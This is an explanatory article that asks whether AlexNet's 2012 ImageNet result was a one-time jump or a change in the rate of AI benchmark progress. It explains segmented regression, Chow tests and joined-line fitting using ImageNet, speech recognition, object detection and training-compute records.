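# Was 2012 a jump or a bend in AI progress? Testing for breaks in short benchmark records

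## Jumps, bends and the ImageNet record of 2010–2014

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress largely with benchmarks, shared sets of test problems with an agreed scoring rule. A benchmark's state-of-the-art record, or performance frontier, is the best published result up to each date. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, now called AlexNet, cut the winning error rate in a yearly image-labelling contest from 25.8 to 16.4 percent. Within two years almost every entrant used the same kind of network, and 2012 became the usual date for the arrival of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

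People have given three answers to whether the long-run trend changed in 2012, which is a separate question from whether AlexNet was important. Some see a jump, or level shift, which is a one-time displacement of the trend line after which progress may continue at its old rate. Others see a bend, also called a kink or slope change, where the rate changes but the level does not move at that moment. Still others see smooth acceleration, where the rate rises gradually and there is no break date to find. The distinction matters for extrapolation because the old rate is still the right guide to later years after a pure jump, but not after a bend.

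Descriptions of the ImageNet record differ on how abrupt progress was. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest's first five years, calls 2012 a "turning point for large-scale object recognition" but also reports "a steady reduction of error every year" among the winning entries. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorts benchmark records by shape and uses ImageNet as its example of continuous growth, as opposed to stagnation followed by a burst.

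### The contest and its winners

ImageNet is a database of hand-labelled photographs, with about 14 million by 2014. An annual contest based on it began in 2010. Entrants trained their systems on roughly 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 category labels, and then used them to label test photographs without access to the correct labels.

The headline score is top-5 error, the fraction of test images on which none of a system's guesses, up to five per image, matches the official label. AlexNet's 16.4 percent means about 16,400 misses on 100,000 test photographs. The organisers allowed several guesses because each photograph has a single official label even if it contains several things, so a system that sees a strawberry and an apple cannot know which one the label names. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers at first also computed the error on the single most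 confident guess, and a "hierarchical" error that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5. For comparison, the five people who tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) got between 74 and 89 percent of images right, with a median of 81. They were staff and friends of AI Impacts, a research project on how AI develops, and had no special training.

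The winners of 2010 and 2011 computed hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and passed them to a fairly simple classifier. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered under the team name SuperVision, learned its own features from raw pixel values. It was a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, and it had 60 million adjustable parameters. The team trained it for about a week on two graphics processors. ImageNet's official results list two error rates for SuperVision, 16.4 percent with only the contest's training images and 15.3 percent with extra images, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Sources cite both SuperVision figures, but Russakovsky and colleagues compare only entries that used the supplied data, which gives the series below.

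| Contest | Results released | Winning entry | Top-5 error | Fall from previous winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 September 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 26 October 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 2.4 points |
| 2012 | 13 October 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 points |
| 2013 | 14 November 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 points |
| 2014 | 18 August 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 5.0 points |

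The release dates come from the contest's yearly announcements: ImageNet (2010), ImageNet (2011), ImageNet (2012), ImageNet (2013) and ImageNet (2014).

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the 2012 fall in error in years of earlier progress. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 points in the previous year. At that rate, the 9.4-point fall in 2012 would have taken nearly four years. One of those years would have passed anyway, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. The same calculation puts it four years early using the logarithm of the error and six using its reciprocal. All three figures are below the ten-year threshold AI Impacts used to judge the result. However, the contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

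### One equation for a jump and a bend

A single equation covers a jump, a bend, both together or neither:

y = a + b·t + L·D + S·(t − T)·D + noise

Here y is the score at time t, a is the height of the trend line at time zero, and b is its slope before the break. T is the date of the break, and D is 0 before T and 1 from T on. L is the size of the jump. S is the change in slope, and it is multiplied by (t − T), the time since the break, so its effect grows each year. Noise is anything else that moves a result off the line.

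This method of fitting straight lines to different stretches of a series is called segmented regression. Health researchers use it heavily because they often know the day a policy or programme began. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses from school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes it as the most common method for such before-and-after series. *Evaluation of a quality improvement intervention for obstetric and neonatal care* fits the same equation to the monthly share of women who received particular services at health facilities in six Indian states.

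An invented benchmark illustrates the coefficients. Its error starts at 30 percent and falls by 2 points a year, with the break at year 2 and no noise. L and S are negative here because a lower error is better.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (L = 0, S = 0) | 30 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| Jump only (L = −8) | 30 | 28 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Bend only (S = −3) | 30 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 16 |
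| Both (L = −8, S = −3) | 30 | 28 | 18 | 13 | 8 |

With a jump only, the error drops by 10 points in year 2 (the usual 2 plus the extra 8) and then goes back to falling by 2 a year. With a bend only, the year-2 result is still on the old line, because t − T is zero at the break, and the error starts falling by 5 points a year in year 3. For ImageNet, a pure bend dated to the 2012 contest therefore puts AlexNet's score on the old trend, while a bend dated to the 2011 contest makes AlexNet the first result at the new rate.

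Smooth acceleration has no row in the table because it has no break date. For example, an error that went 30, 29, 27, 24, 20 would fall by 1, 2, 3 and then 4 points. We can describe this by dropping D and either adding a curved term, such as a multiple of t², or changing the scale so that the curve becomes a straight line. With only five points, such a curve can come very close to a bend. The best-fitting quadratic passes within about half a point of every number in the bend-only row.

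### The statistical terms, on five points

A **transform** is a function applied to the scores before fitting, such as the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate. Analysts use one because the equation fits straight lines, and progress may be straight on one scale and curved on another. The raw percentage may be a poor scale because, as AI Impacts argues, cutting an error rate from 50 percent to 49 should be easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1. The 2012 fall is the largest of the four in percentage points, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal proportional cuts, the largest is in 2014, when the error fell by 43 percent, against 36 percent in 2012.

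A **residual** is the gap between an observed value and the fitted model's value for the same date. A straight line fitted to the five raw error rates, with the contests counted as a year apart, falls by 5.7 points a year and puts the 2011 error at 23.5 percent. The winner's actual error that year was 25.8 percent, so the residual is +2.3 points, the largest of the five; AlexNet's is −1.4. Very little of this scatter comes from the scoring, because the test sets are large. Russakovsky and colleagues' 99.9 percent confidence interval for AlexNet's error runs only from 16.04 to 16.80. The noise in the equation comes mostly from the uneven timing of good ideas and of teams able to carry them out.

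**Residual degrees of freedom** are the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters. One straight line has two parameters, a and b, so five points leave three degrees of freedom. The full equation has four parameters even when T is fixed in advance, so five points leave one. With the break at 2012, the first line passes exactly through the 2010 and 2011 results, as a line can through any two points. The other three results lie within 0.1 point of a second line. This fit is less impressive than it looks, because the first two results had to fit exactly and almost any three falling numbers would fit a line fairly well.

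A **p-value** is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no break, only noise. By convention, many researchers treat a value under 0.05 as evidence of a break. In a series with hundreds of points, an estimated jump reaches that threshold when it is about twice its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. With one degree of freedom, it has to be 12.7 times its standard error, because the data give only a very rough estimate of the size of the noise.

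**Power** is the probability that a test detects a break of a given size when there is one. It rises with the size of the break and the number of points, and falls with the scatter. Suppose each series has five evenly spaced results, a break at the third, and independent, normally distributed noise. If the full equation is fitted to each one, a true jump ten times the typical scatter would reach p < 0.05 in only about a quarter of them. The **false positive rate** is the probability that a test reports a break in a series that has none. It should be 5 percent for a test with a 0.05 threshold, provided that the test's assumptions hold.

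### Why these records are hard to test

Few benchmark records have many points. Ott and colleagues collected 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and found results at three or more dates for only 51 percent of them. Their study of curve shapes required at least five record-setting results over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks. The five ImageNet winners would only just qualify. The equation also needs at least two points on each side of the break to estimate both slopes, and ImageNet has exactly two before 2012. We can't simply extend the series backwards with the older PASCAL VOC contest, which began in 2005, because it had 20 object categories and ImageNet had 1,000.

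The contest's results also came out at uneven intervals, between nine and fourteen months apart. The winning error fell by 4.7 points between the 2012 and 2013 results and by 5.0 points between the 2013 and 2014 results. These drops look like a nearly constant pace, but the first took thirteen months and the second only nine, so the annual rates are about 4.3 and 6.6 points. An analyst who uses calendar years will therefore get a different slope from one who uses release dates, even though the scores are identical.

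A state-of-the-art record can only improve, which violates ordinary regression's assumption that noise is independent and equally likely to push each point above or below the line. A disappointing result leaves the record unchanged, while a lucky one stands until somebody beats it. Records therefore tend to show flat stretches and sudden steps even where the underlying progress is steady. ImageNet's organisers named a new winner each year whatever the previous score, but every winner from 2011 to 2014 beat the one before, so the list of winners and the record coincide. The record also depends on the number of attempts, because the best of many tries will usually beat the best of a few even if the typical entry is no better. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests put together.

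Hindsight is a further difficulty. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) say that proposing in advance what kind of change one expects is an essential step, and one that is often omitted. A health researcher can do that because the date of a new law is known before anybody looks at the hospital figures. But people single out 2012 in the ImageNet record because they have already seen AlexNet's score.

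Finally, researchers move to a harder test as scores near the ceiling, which may lie below 100 percent because some test images have wrong labels. Ott and colleagues give the example of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 categories, where progress levelled off first on the easier CIFAR-10. This turnover often ends a series before it has enough later points to tell a lasting change of rate from a single jump. In 2014 the winning ImageNet error was 6.7 percent, near the 5.1 percent that Russakovsky and colleagues measured for a person who had practised on the categories.

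The test can also change while its name stays the same. The ImageNet organisers swapped 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed about the same. The classification data did not change from 2012 to 2014, so only the last three of the five results come from the same test.

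## The case that 2012 was a jump

The best evidence for a jump comes from a single contest, because changes to the ImageNet test make it hard to compare winners from different years. In 2012 AlexNet had an error of 16.4 percent, and the next-best team, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent. Without AlexNet, the Tokyo team would have won and the record would have stayed at the 25.8 percent reached by the 2011 winner. On this reading, the runner-up's score is an estimate of where the trend stood without deep learning, and the 9.8-point gap is an estimate of L, the size of the jump.

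### What the runner-up comparison controls for

Both scores come from the same test photographs, training images and scoring rule. Changes that affected every team between 2011 and 2012, such as the 90 new dog-breed categories or faster computers, therefore cancel out.

The 2012 test may have been harder than the 2011 test. In its notes to ImageNet, the team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA reported an improvement of about 2 percent over the previous year's training strategy, measured on a separate set of practice images, but Xerox's contest error rose from 25.8 percent in 2011 to 27.1 percent in 2012. If the test did get harder, the drop in the winning error rate from 2011 to 2012 understates what AlexNet achieved, and its lead over the 2012 runner-up is the better measure.

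In ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 results, AlexNet also beat the Tokyo entry on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. Its biggest lead was 52 percentage points, on weasels, while the Tokyo entry's biggest lead was 6 points, on fountains and on jigsaw puzzles.

However, some of the gap would exist without deep learning, because a winner always beats the runner-up. The results Russakovsky and colleagues list for the two earlier contests show how much.

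| Contest | Winner's error | Best other team's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | 5.4 points |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | 5.2 points |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | 9.8 points |

The same reasoning applied to 2011 would credit Xerox with a jump of more than 5 points, though nobody considers that entry a breakthrough. Subtracting the usual gap between first and second place leaves about 4.5 points for 2012. This probably understates AlexNet's advance, because the next three teams were unusually close. Tokyo, Oxford and Xerox had error rates of 26.2, 27.0 and 27.1 percent, so the estimate for conventional methods hardly depends on which of them came second.

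The agreement between those teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five of AlexNet's rivals used Fisher vectors, which condense hand-designed descriptions of image patches into one long list of numbers. Their scores show the limit of that family of methods in 2012, but not how well methods that nobody entered would have done.

The size of the gap also depends on which teams entered. In a second task, teams had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. AlexNet's team had 34.2 percent error against 50.0 for Oxford, a gap of nearly 16 points. But the University of Amsterdam, which had won that task in 2011 with 42.5 percent error, did not enter it in 2012. The lead over Amsterdam's 2011 score is about 8 points, half as large.

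According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, AlexNet was the first to combine deep networks, large datasets and computing on graphics processors, and each needed the others. Every contestant had the data, but AlexNet also trained for a week on two graphics processors. Its lead over the runner-up therefore cannot separate the effect of the learning method from that of the computing power.

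The comparison between deep networks and conventional methods doesn't extend to later years, because most entrants had switched to convolutional networks by 2013. The gap between first and second place shrank to just over 1 point that year, but both entries were deep networks. Few conventional methods remained to serve as a control group, so we don't know what their error would have been in 2013 or 2014. The comparison therefore measures the size of the jump in 2012 but cannot show whether the slope changed too.

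### The same kind of fall in speech recognition

Speech recognition had a comparable result a year before AlexNet. Recognisers of the time paired a hidden Markov model, which handles the order of sounds, with Gaussian mixtures, statistical curves that score how well a short slice of audio matches each sound. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network of up to nine hidden layers, trained on more than 300 hours of speech. On recorded phone calls from the Switchboard benchmark, the word error rate (words misrecognised, left out or wrongly inserted, as a share of the words spoken) fell by about a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. On four other tasks that matched the training data less well, the relative cut was between 22 and 28 percent.

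This experiment is cleaner than the ImageNet contest in one respect, because the same researchers reported both figures and the systems differed mainly in the component they had swapped. But it compares two methods rather than tracking a record over time. The figures are also for single-pass, speaker-independent recognition, in which the system makes one attempt and does not adapt to the speaker. If the best published systems of 2011 used several passes or adapted to each speaker, the record would have moved by a different amount.

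The gain also came in stages. Seide and colleagues mention that an earlier version of the method, trained on tens of hours of speech, had cut errors by 16 percent. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) put the reduction on Switchboard at over 40 percent and called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. The figures of 16, 33 and over 40 percent come from different set-ups, so they don't form a series, but a rise of that size within about three years looks more like a steep climb than a single step.

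The two falls aren't independent evidence either. According to the Computer History Museum, Hinton's students in Toronto were training networks on graphics processors for both speech and images by the late 2000s, and their first successes were in speech.

### Which fields had a jump

If deep learning causes jumps, other records should show one when neural networks arrived. A 2017 survey on a personal blog checked this for several fields. Its author judged the charts by eye and fitted no models.

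| Field | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Jump | A dramatic improvement on ImageNet with the 2012 winner |
| Speech recognition | Jump | Progress on conversational speech was levelling off until deep networks arrived in 2011 |
| Chess | No jump from deep learning | Ratings rose roughly in a line, apart from a step in 2008 that the author put down to hardware |
| Go | No clear jump | DeepMind's AlphaGo was far stronger than earlier programs but used much more hardware and data |
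| Language tasks | No jump | Scores on word analogies rose steadily without deep learning, and on question answering the first neural networks were about on trend |
| Translation | Unclear | Automatic scores had not clearly improved, but human raters strongly preferred Google's neural system of 2016 |
| Atari games | Unclear | There were no results from before deep learning to compare with |

The chess verdict has some outside support. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies of abrupt technological progress, the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 show no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

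The fields where the survey found no jump serve as a second control group. Computers got faster in every field, including chess, so a general speed-up around 2012 can't by itself explain a step that appeared only in images and speech. But these fields are weak evidence of what deep learning does once it takes over a field, because it had not yet taken over most of them. An early chess engine based on deep learning, from 2015, played at about the level of late-1990s programs. The survey also predates the large language models that later transformed the language tasks. Its evidence for jumps comes from only two fields, with jumps dated 2011 and 2012.

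The author later corrected one of the survey's claims. The original text said that progress in image recognition slowed after 2012, based on shrinking yearly gains in accuracy. Readers pointed out that these gains are bound to shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. After switching to the negative logarithm of the error rate, the author described ImageNet progress as roughly linear from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012.

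That revised description is almost exactly a pure jump, in which a trend line shifts once to a new level and then continues at its old slope. The contest winners' results don't quite fit it. The winning error fell by 9 percent of its previous value in 2011, before AlexNet, and by 29 and 43 percent in 2013 and 2014. The old rate had not resumed by 2014, so even on the logarithmic scale the step is only part of what happened.

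The survey's author also doubted whether the jumps in images and speech were larger than extra processing power would have produced anyway. The author found that in games, exponential growth in hardware had produced roughly linear growth in ratings. A field that suddenly started using much more hardware could therefore show a step in its record even if its methods had improved only in their ability to use that hardware.

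### Testing for a jump at a known date

A formal test uses the segmented-regression equation, in which D is a **dummy variable** that switches on at the break date. To test for a jump alone, we set S, the change in slope, to zero, fit the other coefficients, and divide the estimate of L, the size of the jump, by its standard error to get the t-statistic. Fitted to the five ImageNet winners with the contests a year apart, this version gives a jump of 4.5 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The t-statistic is about 2.2, but with two residual degrees of freedom it would have to reach 4.3 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

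Setting S to zero forces the slope to be the same on both sides of the break. This makes it what Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, call a partial structural change model, one in which only some coefficients can change. They note that such a model can give more precise estimates and more powerful tests. But if the slope did change, the model still fits one slope to both periods and gets the size of the jump wrong. Allowing S to vary raises the estimated ImageNet jump from 4.5 points to 7.0.

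The **Chow test** lets every coefficient change and asks whether two separate lines fit better than one. For each fit we add up the squared residuals to get the residual sum of squares, or RSS. The test statistic is

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2k)]

RSS₀ comes from one line through all the points, and RSS₁ and RSS₂ come from separate lines through the points before and after the break. n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters per line, here 2. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit from allowing a second line, per extra parameter, and the bottom is the remaining scatter. If there was no break, and the noise is independent, normally distributed and equally large on both sides, F should be around 1.

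Suppose a benchmark has yearly error rates of 30, 29, 25, 24, 14, 13, 9 and 8 percent, and we decided in advance to test for a break between the fourth and fifth years.

1. One line through all eight points gives RSS₀ = 28.3.
2. Separate lines through each half give RSS₁ = 1.8 and RSS₂ = 1.8.
3. The top of the fraction is (28.3 − 3.6) / 2, or about 12.3, and the bottom is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.
4. F is therefore about 13.7. The 5 percent threshold for 2 and 4 degrees of freedom is 6.9, so the test reports a break.

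A pure bend can produce a large F as easily as a pure jump can, so we need the coefficients to tell which kind of break occurred. In this example the break is a pure jump, because both lines fall by 2.2 points a year, making S zero, and the second line starts 7.2 points below where the first would have been. With only five data points, the threshold for F rises from 6.9 to 199.5. Whether the ImageNet winners exceed it on raw percentages depends on whether the last three error rates are given to one decimal place or two.

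In economics, *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) distinguished three kinds of break in a trend. The level can change once while the slope stays the same (S = 0 in the segmented-regression equation), the slope can change alone (L = 0), or both can change. Perron modeled the crash of 1929 as a change in level and the oil shock of 1973 as a change in the slope of American output. Technology records can also change in both ways. AI Impacts found that a new superconductor in 1987 arrived about 140 years ahead of trend, and that the record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

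Perron wanted to know whether economic shocks are permanent. In a series with a **unit root**, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so every shock shifts the level for good. The alternative is that the series returns to a stable trend after a shock. Perron showed that standard tests cannot tell these apart when the stable trend contains a single break, because the break makes it look as if all shocks last.

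The same point applies to benchmarks. A published method remains available, so every advance in a record is permanent, and the record may behave more like a unit-root series than like points scattered around a line. In that case there is a small jump every year, and the question is whether 2012's was unusually large. If the other three falls in the winning error are a fair sample of ordinary years, a fall at least as far from their average as AlexNet's 9.4 points would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. That figure is probably too low, because 2012 was chosen for testing on the basis of its fall being the largest. Zivot and Andrews raised a similar objection to Perron's choice of dates in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash*.

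### The reply: two contests are not a trend

Calling AlexNet a jump requires knowing the trend before it, and ImageNet had held only two contests before 2012. A line through their winning error rates, 28.2 and 25.8 percent, predicts 23.4 percent for 2012. AlexNet came in 7.0 points below that, and AI Impacts' estimate that it arrived three years early uses the same line. But a line can always fit two points exactly, so the data before 2012 don't show how far a typical year strays from the trend.

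We can at least estimate how much scatter it would take to account for AlexNet's result. Suppose each winner's error falls above or below the true line at random, with a typical deviation of σ points. The prediction for 2012 is twice the 2011 error minus the 2010 error, so it includes double the 2011 deviation as well as the 2010 deviation. With the scatter in the 2012 result added, the typical gap between prediction and outcome is the square root of 6 times σ, or about 2.4σ. AlexNet's 7.0-point gap is more than twice that only if σ is below about 1.4 points.

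The contest results suggest that σ could easily be larger. If the 2010 winner, NEC-UIUC, had not entered, Xerox would have won that year with an error of 33.6 percent. The fall to 25.8 percent in 2011 would have been 7.8 points. Extending that line would have given a forecast of 18.0 percent for 2012, which AlexNet would have beaten by only 1.6 points. If Xerox had instead skipped 2011, the winning error would have risen to 31.0 percent that year, and the same method would have given a 2012 forecast of 33.8 percent. One team's decision to enter can move the forecast by 5 to 10 points, about the size of the jump itself.

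In its wider collection, AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust only when the earlier trend is clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it. Across 38 technological trends, it found 88 discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and only 20 of them were robust. AlexNet did not reach the ten-year threshold.

Defenders of the jump can answer that comparing AlexNet with the 2012 runner-up needs no results from earlier years. But the comparison assumes that the runner-up was a good measure of what conventional methods could do in 2012, and scores for those methods also changed a lot from year to year. The Tokyo team's error was 44.6 percent in 2010, 36.0 percent in 2011 and 26.2 percent in 2012. The 2012 drop, achieved without deep learning, was as large as the gap between the team and AlexNet that year.

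## The case that 2012 was a bend

The case for a bend rests mainly on the years after AlexNet. The winning ImageNet error kept falling about as fast as it had in 2012, whereas after a pure jump it would have returned to its slow decline of 2010–2011. On this reading, deep learning mattered because researchers could keep improving it, and AlexNet was the first result at the new rate.

### ImageNet before and after 2012

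The table compares falls in the natural logarithm of the winning error. A fall of 0.09 means the error dropped by about 9 percent, and a fall of 0.45 means it dropped by 36 percent.

| Contest | Winning error | Fall in log error | Fall per year between release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
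| 2014 | 6.7% | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The log of the winning error fell by an average of 0.45 a year in 2013 and 2014, which matches AlexNet's fall in 2012 and is five times the fall in 2011. If the old rate had returned after 2012, the winning error in 2014 would have been about 13.7 percent, twice the actual figure. The pace is also steady when measured by release dates, with log error falling by 0.47 a year up to AlexNet's result and by 0.49 a year from then to August 2014. AlexNet's fall does stand out in percentage points, so whether the five results look like a jump or a bend depends partly on the scale.

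The old rate is the weak part of this comparison because it comes from only two contests. If NEC-UIUC had not entered in 2010, the fall from 2010 to 2011 would have been 0.26, and the later rate would be less than twice the old one.

### Longer records that cross 2012

Two benchmarks with longer histories cover some of the missing years. One is the detection task of PASCAL VOC, in which a system must find each object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The usual score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding every object with few false alarms. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) describes a plateau after 2010, when the best systems still relied on hand-designed features. In 2014, R-CNN applied deep learning to the task by running a network like AlexNet on about 2,000 candidate regions of each photograph. The score on the 2007 test set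 rose from 33.7 to 58.5.

The score kept rising. SPPNet reached 59.2 later in 2014, and in 2015 Fast R-CNN reached 70.0, Faster R-CNN 73.2 and SSD 76.8. Several of these gains came from fixing a known weakness in an earlier design. R-CNN needed 14 seconds per photograph because it ran its network separately on every region, so SPPNet ran the network once per photograph and reused the result. Faster R-CNN also used a network to propose the regions. R-CNN cut the shortfall from a perfect 100 by 37 percent, and later systems cut the remaining shortfall by 44 percent by the end of 2015.

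Detection had both a jump and a faster rate of progress, so a bend alone can't account for this record. The jump came with R-CNN, more than a year after AlexNet, and R-CNN's first score was far above anything the plateau would have predicted. The R-CNN paper, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), has a fairly clean comparison on the 2010 test set, where R-CNN scored 53.7 and an earlier system that used the same method for proposing regions scored 35.1.

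AI Impacts also found jumps and bends together in its wider collection of technologies. Of 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, AI Impacts thinks the 1987 superconductor brought a new rate of progress more than a jump. If the pattern is real, an apparent jump is often just the start of faster growth, so people who see one should expect more fast progress. But AI Impacts describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

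The other long record is the word error rate on Switchboard, the telephone-speech benchmark. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) traces it back to 1995. The last two figures in the table come from *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). The early figures come from different evaluations, so the rates are rough.

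| Date | Developer | Word error rate | Fall in log error per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% | |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | 0.16 |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | 0.06 |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 0.06 |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.19 |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | 0.21 |

Extending the 2000–2004 rate to 2015 gives an error of 7.9 percent, almost exactly what IBM got. This at first seems to count against a bend in 2012. The faster rate shows up only after 2015.

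The eleven-year gap between two of the rows may hide a flat stretch followed by a steep one. Saon and colleagues describe 2004 as the peak of development for the older Gaussian-mixture systems. If the record had stayed at 15.2 percent until deep networks arrived in 2011, it would then have fallen by 0.16 a year up to 2015, nearly three times the rate of 2000–2004. But the record also fell by 0.16 a year from 1995 to 2000. Deep learning may have returned speech recognition to its earlier pace, which would make the slow years after 2000 the unusual period.

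Some of the later progress didn't come from deep networks either. IBM's 2015 system had an error rate 2.4 points lower than its previous best. Saon and colleagues attribute about 0.9 of those points to better statistics on word sequences and an older type of language model, neither of which is a neural network.

### The bend in training compute

The clearest change of slope is in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected estimates for 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to advance the state of the art and meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. They calculated compute from either the system's design or its training time and hardware, and they expect most estimates to be accurate within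 a factor of two. They fitted a separate straight line to the logarithm of compute in each era.

| Assumed start of the new era | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months (19 systems) | 5.6 months (98 systems) |
| 2012 | 19.6 months (26 systems) | 5.7 months (91 systems) |

Growth in training compute rose from about 1.5-fold a year to more than fourfold a year, and both rates are nearly the same whether the new era starts in 2010 or 2012. The 95 percent intervals for the doubling time are far apart. With a 2010 start, they run from 16 to 31 months before and from 5.0 to 6.2 months after. The old rate is roughly that of Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years, so before 2010 compute grew about as fast as better chips alone would have allowed.

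Sevilla and colleagues saw "no noticeable discontinuities" at the transition, as expected from a pure bend. They judged this from the chart, because they fitted the lines separately and didn't test for a gap. Their fitted values give this judgement some support. With a 2010 start, the old line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the new one begins at about 10¹⁵, five times higher. With a 2012 start, the new line begins more than thirty times above the end of the old one. This gap is probably larger because the later boundary puts the first fast years into the slow period. The old line, still fitted mostly to slow years, then ends too low, which makes a misdated bend look like a jump.

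They prefer 2010 as the start because much of what people associate with AlexNet already existed by then. Researchers had trained networks of AlexNet's type on graphics processors since at least 2006, and by 2010 some networks had nine hidden layers, about as many as AlexNet. Deep networks had also beaten earlier methods on handwritten digits and on a language task. If the bend came in 2010, the ImageNet contest has almost no results from before it, because the contest began in September of that year.

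The trend in training compute shows that developers increased their use of computing power at a faster rate, but it does not measure performance. A bend in compute would produce a bend in scores if each doubling of compute improved scores by about the same amount, as it roughly did in games such as chess. That may not hold elsewhere, and measuring progress per unit of compute is a separate exercise.

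The early trend is also based on only 19 systems in 58 years. Sevilla and colleagues expect that a larger sample would include more small, little-cited experiments from recent decades than from early ones, because old papers are harder to find. They think this would slightly lengthen the estimated doubling time before 2010.

### Fitting two joined lines

To test for a bend alone, we use **joined segmented regression**, in which the two lines have to meet at the break date. It is the general equation with L, the size of the jump, set to zero:

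y = a + b·t + S·(t − T)₊ + noise

The **hinge term**, (t − T)₊, is zero up to the break date T and t − T after it. If T is the date of the 2011 contest, the term's values for the five contests are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. When we know T in advance, ordinary regression can estimate a, b and S.

If the contests are treated as a year apart and the kink is placed at 2011, log error on ImageNet falls by 0.08 a year before the kink and 0.44 a year after it. The estimated change in slope, S, is −0.36 with a standard error of 0.10, which gives a t-statistic of about −3.5. With two residual degrees of freedom, its absolute value would need to reach 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result is suggestive (p is about 0.07) but not significant. Moving the kink to the 2012 contest cuts the absolute value to 1.6, so a bend fits the data best if AlexNet is the first result on the new line.

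Usually we don't know T, and one regression can't estimate it because it sits inside the hinge term. The simplest solution is to try many dates and keep the one with the smallest residual sum of squares. In Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, a guide to a software package of that name, the author points out that this is slow when there are several kinks. It can also make the other standard errors too small, because each fit treats the date as known. His alternative estimates the date along with everything else. On the ImageNet winners it works like this:

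1. Guess a date for the kink, say halfway between the 2011 and 2012 contests.
2. Fit a regression with a hinge at that date and an extra term that allows a gap between the two lines. The first line goes through the 2010 and 2011 results and falls by 0.09 a year. The second goes as close as it can to the last three results and falls by 0.45 a year.
3. Measure the gap at the guessed date. The first line is 0.148 above the second.
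4. Divide the gap by the change in slope, which gives 0.148 / −0.359, or about −0.41 years. Moving the guess back by that much puts the kink about a month after the 2011 contest, where the two lines cross.
5. Repeat until the gap is close to zero. Here the second round gives the same date, so the method stops.

The estimated date of the kink can depend on the first guess. If we start halfway between the 2012 and 2013 contests, the method converges to a kink nearly seven months after AlexNet's result, even though the residual sum of squares is almost three times as large. Muggeo recommends starting from several guesses for this reason. He also warns that if the gap between the two lines stays large at the final date, two joined lines are probably the wrong model.

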